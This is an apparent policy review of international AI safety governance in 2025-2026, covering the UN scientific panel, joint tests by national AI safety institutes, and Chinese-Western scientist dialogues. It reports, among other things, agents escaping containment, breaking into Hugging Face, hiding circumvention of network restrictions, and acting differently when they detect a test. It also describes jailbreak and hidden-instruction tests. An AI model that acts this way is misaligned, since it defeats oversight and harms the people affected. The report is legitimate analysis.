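In July, a week after the launch, the same critics had raised a more basic problem. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not shown that it was independent of industry or states. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and it does not publish its members' own interests. It warns that companies assess themselves, yet relies heavily on evidence from companies. It also presents a "broad consensus" without showing where its members disagreed.

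Tucker and colleagues say that this is not evidence of capture. Dignum sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from someone who wanted it to fail. Their proposals include full declarations of interest, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled funding, and a firewall between the panel and its secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy agenda. Other bodies already do some of this. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' interests, and an IPCC committee reviews confidential disclosures.

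There does not seem to be a point-by-point reply, but the September press release answers one question by stating that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. Governments therefore lack the line-by-line veto they have at the IPCC. The questions about money are still open, and became more awkward on 25 September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts".

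Tucker and colleagues also ask why the July report emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk. They say this emphasis matches the research of some of the panel's best-known members, and that readers cannot tell whether it reflects a considered judgement or just who sits on the panel. It is not clear that the July report has this emphasis, since most of its main findings concern inequality, languages, human rights and the conditions for using AI well. The criticism fits the September brief better, because the panel put aside the subjects it had planned to cover and wrote about one that Bengio has worked on for years. But the break-in was also among the most important AI events of the summer, and any panel with the power to publish urgent briefs would have been tempted to write about it.

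Publishing the members' interests would take little effort, and it is hard to see what the panel gains by waiting. In February, the representative of Britain, which voted for the panel, asked it to agree on how it would use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to make those procedures public.

### What governments did next

The best evidence of an effect comes from the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, where the panel presented its report to the states in plenary. Tanner and colleagues record a later discussion among policy experts, some of whom thought the report had given the UN a diagnosis that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. If they are right, the report had a modest effect, because governments had ranked capacity-building first in the consultations beforehand, while most other groups had ranked safety first. The report cannot have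 done much to set the agenda, since the consultations had been running for six months before the meeting. The European Union spoke in Geneva of the need for a credible scientific baseline, but it had supported the panel from the start. The United States sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

On 23 September, two days after the brief, Bengio addressed the UN Security Council. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he called for governments to license frontier AI and require liability insurance, and for a shared system for reporting incidents. He described agents that had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks, but did not cite the brief. The panel may have helped him get the invitation, although he was famous enough to be invited without it. The speech also tests the separation of science from policy that he had defended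 in July. He was entitled to recommend policies, but a diplomat who heard him do so might not remember that the panel he co-chairs had deliberately made no recommendations in its brief.

Bengio also told the Council he was encouraged that Guterres and the leaders of many countries had called that week for control of frontier AI. The panel had timed its brief for their meeting, but the timing alone does not show that any of them was responding to it. Guterres had promoted the panel himself and had already asked, in Geneva in July, for a global system of governance, so at most the panel gave him better arguments for something he already wanted.

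*Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported the brief's main findings on the day of publication, including the suggestion that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Chinese officials almost certainly saw the coverage, but it doesn't show that the brief influenced policy.

The panel has no leverage over anyone. In June the US Commerce Department made Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide, and it reversed the order 18 days later, the night before the panel's launch. That order affected the availability of AI more than the panel could in three years. When a reporter asked the co-chairs why they had not proposed an international body to examine models before release, Bengio repeated that making recommendations was not their role. But if a government eventually adopts something from the panel's reports,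 nobody will be able to attribute that to pressure from the panel.

### What the mandate adds, and what it costs

The panel's mandate has already protected it from its most powerful opponent, the United States, which voted against the appointments and lost. The panel has since published twice, and two of its members are American. No single government can end it before February 2029. The International AI Safety Report has also continued after losing American support, but its survival would be at serious risk if Britain withdrew.

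The panel's mandate does not guarantee its funding, however. The panel depends on money from three governments and a private fund, and the UN is in no position to cover a shortfall. Guterres said at the launch that unpaid contributions had hamstrung the UN. If Germany or Japan withdrew its support, the panel would still exist in law but might struggle to produce much.

The mandate caused delays mainly at the beginning. Almost two years passed between the Global Digital Compact and the preliminary report, whereas Bengio's earlier group published within about six months of the Bletchley summit. Since then the panel has worked quickly, perhaps too quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the IPCC takes six to seven years over each assessment, which leaves time for extensive review of the drafts. The UN panel has to report every year, on a date timed to suit diplomats. It could lose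 more credibility from a rushed mistake than from a late report, particularly while its procedures are unclear.

The panel also has competition for the attention of poorer countries. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that no Western countries and few African ones took part, and that experts thought the organisation was more about optics than clear commitments. It offers help in building AI capacity, so it does not compete with the panel as a source of science. But most governments say they want capacity, and a country that can get models and training through Shanghai may not care much about an annual report. China has kept both options open by voting for the panel and asking it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

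The panel's next annual report is due for the second session of the Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. That session is the last under the dialogue's current mandate. Unless the General Assembly extends that mandate, the panel will have no dialogue to report to for the rest of its term, almost two years.

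## The network of national AI safety institutes

The members of the international network of AI safety institutes, government bodies such as Britain's AISI, run tests themselves, while the scientists behind the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel rely mostly on other people's tests. Ten of these bodies launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024, and the same ten still made up the network in July 2026. They come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

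The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began with a mission statement that set out four aims. The members planned to do research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, work towards common best practices for testing it, develop shared ways of interpreting the results, and help countries in every region to take part. They attached "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" to all four, and set no deadlines. They also issued a joint statement on risk assessments and announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch. (NIST is the US standards agency, and the American institute is part of it.)

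The network makes no rules and cannot inspect a company or delay the release of a model. Some member governments may be able to do these things under their own laws.

### Three rounds of joint tests

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran the same public tests on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They mainly wanted to know whether they would get the same results, and at first they did not. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) acknowledges that two of the tests were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but that didn't matter much for comparing the institutes' results.

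| Institute | School maths problems (% correct) | Reading comprehension (F1 score) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On the maths problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples, yet their first scores were 6.5 points apart. The teams then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their software extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After they fixed these differences, the gap almost disappeared.

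The results of the reading test, which included some questions with no answer in the text, were harder to reconcile because neither team had made a mistake. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions, while the British team gave basic instructions. The American F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was over nine points higher. Both approaches are defensible, since the American one comes closer to measuring the best the model can do and the British one comes closer to measuring what a casual user would get. But if a government used a score as a safety threshold, the wording of the prompt could determine whether a model passed.

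The American team also found that Llama did much better in English than in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The network's next exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, focused on languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented early work from it in Paris in February 2025, and *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules.

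Human reviewers judged an average of 85% of one model's answers acceptable, and 74% of the other's. Results in other languages were usually no more than 10 to 15% behind those in English. Jailbreaks were the most effective way to get unacceptable answers, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models answered acceptably only about half the time.

The exercise also tested the common practice of using one language model to judge another's answers. The judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Often a model had given a warning and then helped anyway, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. For example, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The model explained what the test would need and recommended talking to a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer, but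 the human reviewer did not.

Translation caused less obvious problems. The Canadian reviewers, who assessed the Cantonese answers as Hong Kong immigrants in Canada might see them, noticed that a prompt about infringing the copyright of *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada. Vij and colleagues also did only one run per language and used few reviewers, so small differences between languages mean little.

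### Testing agents

The network published its largest exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one led by Britain on hacking.

In Singapore's strand, two agents each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but a malicious instruction was hidden in a file or web page. Still others were vague enough that an agent might send private data to the wrong person. One agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%.

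An agent could fail these tests without causing harm, either by refusing a harmless task or by being unable to work the tools needed for a vague one. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks because they could not carry them out. The Canadian reviewers found that one agent leaked less in Farsi than in English, and suspected that it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi. They expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. A single pass rate can therefore make it hard to tell a safe agent from an incompetent one, and Seah and colleagues recommend a separate rate for each type of task.

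Automated judging also became less reliable. One judge model disagreed with the human reviewers on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. Some agents seemed to notice they were in a simulation. One created a fake identity and applied for a social security number with it, then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". An agent that can tell a test from real work may behave differently in each, which makes the test less informative.

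For the hacking strand, the British, EU and Australian teams ran two open-weight models on 119 security puzzles and changed one setting at a time. Most settings made little difference. Agents solved almost no extra puzzles when they could process 5 million tokens of text instead of 2.5 million, and ten attempts per puzzle were hardly more informative than five. Faults in the test environment mattered more. A keyword search found signs of them in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one puzzle, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py".

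The report itself contains a slip of this kind. In the detailed results, Model E gets worse as its output becomes more random and Model F hardly changes, but the recommendations swap the two models. Either way, the advice is to tune the settings for each model before testing it.

Ten governments learned in some detail from the exercises how tests go wrong, which some of them could not easily have learned alone. The exercises did not show whether any leading model was safe to release, nor did the participants intend them to.

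### A network without "safety" in its name

Political support for the network's original purpose fell soon after the launch. The British institute dropped "Safety" from its name on 14 February 2025, according to a note on UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in 2025. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CAISI in June 2025 to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards. The United States is not listed as a participant in the language or agent exercises, although the hacking strand used code that CAISI wrote.

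The United States stayed in the network, however, and CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025. There they agreed to rename the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Neither reason explains why the members removed "safety" from the name, a change that the trade publication MLex put in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The most likely explanation is that the two most powerful members had already dropped the word from the names of their own institutes, and that the others preferred a new name to losing the United States.

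The network has kept working since then. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists eight points on which the members agree, including that evaluators should state their aims in advance and report their uncertainty. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which draws on some of the problems the joint tests exposed. It recommends that evaluators always score outputs in the same way, but allows them to adapt their prompts to each model if they want to measure its best performance. This is a sensible answer to the disagreement over the reading test. It also recommends checking an automated judge against human judgements on a representative sample.

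The network looks durable. Its members kept meeting and publishing even though a new American administration took office two months after the launch and both leading institutes got new aims. By contrast, the same administration withheld its support from the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel. The network later dropped "safety" from its name, but its technical work changed less. Its first exercise, under the old name, had already used school maths problems and produced lessons about method.

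There is also a good case that the network has lost much of its purpose. In 2024 the members wanted to minimise harm from advanced AI, and in 2026 they wrote mostly about trust and adoption. They left many of the tests most relevant to severe risks out of the best-practice document, including

- attempts to break a model's safeguards;
- tests of agents;
- tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
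- studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous.

Interpreting results is also out of scope, although it was one of the four aims in the mission statement. The members issued a joint statement on risk assessments at the launch, but in February 2026 they listed as an open question whether evaluations should start from a theory of how harm could occur.

Some of these omissions are reasonable. The document is for new evaluators who will run ready-made tests, and it refers them to more specialised guidance on agents from METR and others. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members will turn to agents next. But guidance on multiple-choice tests was not the most urgent need. The network had published an agent exercise a year earlier, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the month the network met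 in Seoul.

Both readings seem right. The network survived by concentrating on measurement, which the American government still wanted, and gave up its ambition to judge risk, which it had barely begun to act on. American officials may have gained influence. NIST claims that the points agreed in San Diego reflect many of CAISI's efforts, and the July document builds mainly on a NIST draft. It is hard to say whether the network would last without American support, because the United States took part less for a while but never withdrew.

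The network has also not grown. Kenya is still its only African member, and India, which hosted the February 2026 summit, does not belong to it. IDRC, a Canadian funder of development research, included the launch of a separate Global South Network on AI Safety and Evaluation in its summit programme. Governments that want to work on testing may increasingly do so outside the network, despite the promise to include every region.

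### Who uses the methods

The network's members are the most obvious users of its work. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* traces a later project to the agent exercise, in which agents had struggled to handle sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. Singapore ran the project with South Korea, and each institute built its own test environment to see whether the findings depended on the setup. The project changed how two governments test AI, and it probably would not have happened in this form without the network.

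Companies have at least noticed the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, published a brief called *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The brief cites the language exercise's findings that safeguards against jailbreaks are weak and automated judges are unreliable, and recommends that evaluators validate these judges separately for each language. This is better evidence of uptake than a minister's praise. But the brief also relies on academic research with similar findings, and a recommendation does not show that any developer has changed its tests.

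The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) made the July guidance available to evaluators on an official website. Australia had helped write the guidance, so it was distributing the work more than adopting it.

The network could have a stronger effect through the European Union. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers' evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and the network's guidance explains what that involves. The EU's AI Office also has practical experience, as one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). If the office rejected a company's evaluation for a fault it had learned to look for through the network, the network would have influenced a decision with legal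 weight. There is no public example of this yet.

It is not known whether members exchanged anything useful during the AI incidents of 2026. METR and OpenAI published the main public accounts of the Hugging Face break-in on 26 August, OpenAI's under the title *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The members' mission statement has no procedure for incidents. Officials who had met weekly during the pilot could easily have phoned each other, and they would have had good reason not to publicise it. They also had relevant experience to share, because in the fraud and leakage tests Singapore had given the agents imitation tools that could not affect anything outside the test, partly to avoid accidents.

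### Access to models

The joint exercises needed little help from AI companies because most of the models were open-weight. Testing an unreleased model requires access from its developer. The American and British institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes "a limited period of pre-deployment access". NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes a similar arrangement between the two institutes and OpenAI. The other eight members of the network did not take part in either evaluation.

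The United States has an advantage because Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that its government can pressure, as it did with its order to Anthropic in June 2026. Britain has access even though neither company is based there, so a country can get access without that advantage if the companies see some benefit in its tests. But British access is less secure. A week after the network's launch, Hersey (2024) observed in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* that the British government seemed to be moving away from forcing developers to submit their models. Kenya's institute has neither a leading developer to regulate nor Britain's record of testing, so it depends on other members to share what they learn.

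The institutes may not be able to share much of what they find, and the most important results are the hardest to share. Canada's institute argued in July 2026 for as much transparency as possible, but made an exception for sensitive material on cyberattacks and weapons. The Frontier Model Forum adds that export controls can restrict who may handle some test questions.

Independent evaluators are in a similar position. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asking all frontier AI companies to let outside organisations assess their systems and practices from the inside. The signatories want evaluators to keep editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Their request suggests that access was still largely up to the companies.

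This part of the network's work depends on leverage, unlike most of its work on shared methods. If capabilities keep spreading, every member will be able to test fairly advanced models without permission. The lag of about three months for open-weight models might be tolerable for research, but testing after release does much less to prevent harm, because developers cannot recall the weights if a test reveals a danger.

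### China's absence

China does not belong to the network. Members can still test Chinese open-weight models, and they have tested other models in Mandarin. But the network does not give them access to Chinese models before release or information about how Chinese officials test them.

In the pilot, Singapore and the United States, two friendly governments, used the same model, questions and worked examples, and still needed to exchange code to explain a 6.5-point difference. Without a similar exchange, if Chinese and American officials each measured how well a model could hack and got different answers, neither side could tell whether the difference came from the model or from the test.

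China's absence may be one reason the United States stayed in the network. Chinese experts take part in the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel, the two bodies from which the American government distanced itself. Three cases are too few to establish this, and the network also differs from the other two in being small, technical and useful for setting standards. But NIST states that CAISI takes part to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", among other aims. The United States seems very unlikely to agree to admit China while it has those aims.

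A link outside the network looks more realistic. Xiao proposed a joint technical group for the official US–China dialogue. That group could start by repeating the pilot with an open-weight model and a harmless public test, so neither government would have to reveal a secret or ask a company for access. The two teams would probably get different scores and would have to show each other their code to find out why.

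## The International Dialogues on AI Safety and other joint statements by scientists

Since October 2023, some of the best-known Chinese and Western scientists have met five times in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a track-two series, and signed a statement each time. They started these meetings without waiting for their governments to set up a joint technical group.

Yoshua Bengio started the series with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Yao, like Bengio, has won the Turing Award, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. All four have signed every statement.

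| Date | Place | Co-host | Main subject of the statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | none named | the need for joint action |
| March 2024 | Beijing | Beijing Academy of AI | red lines for AI systems |
| September 2024 | Venice | Berggruen Institute | emergency plans, safety assurance, verification |
| July 2025 | Shanghai | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory | deception and loss of control |
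| April 2026 | London | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Safe AI Forum, an American charity, organises the dialogues. It began as a project inside the research organisation FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Fynn Heide, one of its founders, co-wrote a guide for people who run such meetings, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), which came out on the day of the first dialogue.

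The series' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, states that the forum takes no money from corporate AI labs. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants for the dialogues of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The dialogues have continued through a change of American president, but they never had a government sponsor that could withdraw. Their weak points are probably funding and reliance on four founders.

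Employees of AI companies also attend the dialogues. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance signed the Beijing statement, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. About twenty people signed the first statement, and 32 signed the one from Shanghai, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

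The participants write the statements themselves and do so quickly. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes how the participants in Venice spent the first half of the meeting on the text and then presented it to policy experts who had joined them. In Beijing and Shanghai, they presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the London group drafted and signed its statement within three days.

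The London statement was produced quickly for a text in two languages, and its English and Chinese versions don't quite match. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes both. In the English version, trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at stake, while in the official Chinese translation the figures are hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

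A more important difference is in a footnote defining "non-state actors". The English text defines them as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to. The Chinese text defines them as actors without a government's authorisation. A private hacking group under contract to a government could fit the English definition but not the Chinese one. A diplomat who tried to base an agreement on this statement would soon run into this problem.

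### From a general appeal to red lines, and past them

The Oxford statement asked for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. Five months later the Beijing group was much more specific. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should

- be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless people expressly agree to it and help;
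- take actions to unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

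Most of these lines forbid an ability, but the one on power forbids an action. An ability is easier to test for before release, because evaluators can ask a model to copy itself and see whether it succeeds. They can't easily find out whether it would ever seek power. Someone would also still have to define "unduly", "substantially" and "serious".

The Beijing group also proposed that governments register large training runs, that developers be required to show that their systems will not cross the lines, and that countries require an international audit before granting market access. It asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

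In Venice the participants worked on enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing, while developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. The procedure is clear, but the statement doesn't set the thresholds. Futurism complained that the statement was also rather vague about the risks and how they might arise.

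The Shanghai statement also gave examples of AI systems that had undermined their creators' attempts to control them. It again called for red lines, this time "verifiable" ones, with an international body to coordinate standards.

The London statement is the most practical of the five. It calls on governments and developers to agree on thresholds of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to put these thresholds in a legal compact instead of relying on voluntary promises. It also says that developers of open-weight models should filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, and that governments should require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. It predicts that by April 2027, non-state actors with minimal capacity will have some cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have.

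The London statement does not mention red lines. It reports that some frontier systems can already carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks, so the Beijing red line on cyberattacks was close to being crossed or already had been. The participants proposed limits on who may use such systems, which is more realistic than a red line but concedes a good deal. The statement warns of loss of control only briefly, near the end. Three months later, in the Hugging Face break-in, AI agents did the damage without a malicious user.

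The statements' demands for funding became vaguer over time. The Beijing statement called for a third of research budgets, the Venice statement called for "a significant fraction" of global spending, and the London statement gave no figure.

### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus involves many of the same people but covers only technical research. In April 2025 Singapore invited scientists to agree on which safety problems most needed work. Euronews (2025) reported that representatives of leading AI companies and 11 countries, including the United States and China, attended. Max Tegmark of MIT, who contributed, told Euronews that the Paris summit two months earlier had given the false impression that people disagree about AI safety.

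The first edition sorted research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. More than 100 people met again in May 2026 to update it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) added a fourth area, societal resilience, because incidents were growing despite efforts to prevent them. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including giving an agent no more access than its task needs.

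All four IDAIS founders sit on the steering committee, and at least nine of its 14 members have attended an IDAIS meeting. The wider list of contributors includes employees of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group, and staff of the British, Japanese, South Korean and EU members of the network of AI safety institutes. They worked alongside researchers from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. China is not in the network, but its experts can at least meet people from it in Singapore. The list includes no American official, and everyone on it took part as an individual.

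### What rivals can safely share

Competitors can benefit from helping each other with safety. Casper and Mindermann point to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but work together on safety information and standards. One bad accident anywhere can put people off a technology, so each company benefits when the other has fewer accidents. The Venice statement similarly calls on states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over capabilities.

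The comparison is imperfect because Boeing doesn't fear that Airbus will turn a safer aircraft into a better weapon. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) therefore look for subjects that can be discussed without helping a rival build more capable systems or revealing how capable one's own systems are.

Anomaly detection passes this test. It alerts people when an AI system is behaving in a potentially hazardous way, so that they can step in. Better methods improve this detection without making the model more capable.

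In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This reduces some risks because it makes the model easier to steer. But a model that follows instructions well is also more useful in general, including for cyberattacks.

Other research is harder to classify in advance. Guest and Williams note that interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, seems to have contributed to methods that let models handle longer texts. Tests of hacking ability also pose a problem, because the results reveal how strong a country's models are. The London statement avoids this by asking each leading country to build its own capacity for such tests. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* suggests a more ambitious solution, in which scientists from several countries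 work out how to check a system independently without seeing its weights or its maker's trade secrets.

Sharing safety information should become easier as AI techniques spread. Developers all over the world already use human feedback to train models, so only unpublished know-how about it is still worth guarding. As more capabilities spread through open-weight models, participants in safety discussions will have fewer secrets to leak.

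### Looking for uptake

Zhang Ya-Qin made the strongest claim of influence in 2024, when he said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference when making policies and regulations. He may well know, but he is a founder of the series, and he named no policy. The organisers also report that officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. A news report reposted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* interpreted the officials' presence as tacit endorsement. Their enthusiasm and attendance do not show that they adopted the red lines in policy.

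Other groups have adopted the phrase "red lines". The World Economic Forum (2025) proposed limits on AI behaviour and acknowledged that the Beijing statement had explored a similar concept. Campaigners later asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, but they look unlikely to meet that deadline.

Research funders have not come near the one-third target. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists four philanthropic funders that expect to give a combined $1.7 billion or so to AI safety in 2026, possibly with some double counting, up from roughly $490 million in 2025. Casper and Mindermann put this year's investment in AI above the GDP of a top-30 national economy, or hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers' own safety budgets would have to be enormous to close the gap. There is no sign that a statement from Beijing caused the rise in donations.

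Some of the influence between scientists' statements and company commitments ran from the companies to the scientists. The Venice statement presents its thresholds as a way to build on and harmonise developers' existing voluntary policies.

The better evidence comes from Singapore's signatories. Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads the country's AI safety institute, signed the Beijing and Venice statements, and Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at its media and technology agency, signed the Venice one. Seven months after the Venice meeting, Singapore held its own meeting of Chinese and Western scientists, and Ong contributed to the 2026 edition. The government presumably found the exercise useful, since it paid to repeat it, although it also has its own reasons to host Americans and Chinese together.

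Tino Cuéllar, who co-led the working group behind California's SB 53, also signed the Venice statement. The statement called for incident reporting and safety cases. Of the two, SB 53 requires only incident reporting.

### The *Qiushi* essay

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet that authoritative.

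The scientists had been making similar arguments for some time. The Beijing statement warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks" and said AI systems should not improve themselves without human approval. The Shanghai statement, like the essay, described systems that already resist control. The scientists presented both statements to senior Chinese officials. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, signed both, and two CAICT staff signed the Shanghai one. So people close to the Chinese government knew the argument well.

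The timing suggests that the Hugging Face break-in influenced the *Qiushi* essay more than the scientists' meetings did. The essay came 32 months after the Beijing meeting and 16 months after the one in Shanghai, but only four months after the break-in and two months after the UN panel's brief on it, which Xinhua had reported. According to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), the usual answer in Beijing to a rogue AI could simply be to pull the plug, impose an internet blackout and haul in those responsible. Agents that get around network restrictions and try to hide it are stronger evidence that this might not work than any declaration.

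The essay was also less of a reversal than it looks. In September Chinese officials had dismissed American calls to slow down AI as "fearmongering", and state media called them a "Cold War playbook", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). But the officials were objecting largely to a plan from an American company, Anthropic. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) argues that Beijing wants an equal say in setting standards. Beijing also released an updated AI risk framework while rejecting the American plan, according to *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026). Xi Jinping said in Washington that month that AI must stay under human control.

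Other Chinese sources had made similar points earlier. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns on extreme AI risk, includes a call to ensure that people can "press the stop button at critical moments". In May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign-policy think tank, warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that the think tank cited the International AI Safety Report and pointed to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities.

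There is also some evidence that Chinese official media use foreign scientists selectively. In August 2025 an article on *Qiushi*'s English pages, carried by China Daily (2025), credited Bengio with the view that AI products should be global public goods, and used it to argue for openness and wide access, which was already Chinese policy. The Venice statement that Bengio signed calls AI *safety* a global public good.

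The incidents therefore probably explain the essay's timing, and the scientists may have helped to make its language respectable. Even the scientists' role is uncertain, because the same ideas were available from the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report. An editor's account of where the argument came from would be much stronger evidence than the essay's resemblance to the scientists' statements. The essay is also not yet policy, and its warning would matter more if it appeared in a Chinese rule on testing or releasing frontier models.

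### Preaching to the converted

Sceptics can argue that agreement among the participants is poor evidence that the two governments could agree. Silicon UK reported that Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended the Beijing meeting, found "remarkable agreement" there on safety and the red lines. That is unsurprising if the organisers invite people who already worry about extreme risks. Most signatories also have no power to carry out what they recommend, such as registering a training run or delaying a release. The few who run companies could change their companies' practice, but the red lines they signed were not yet precise enough to test.

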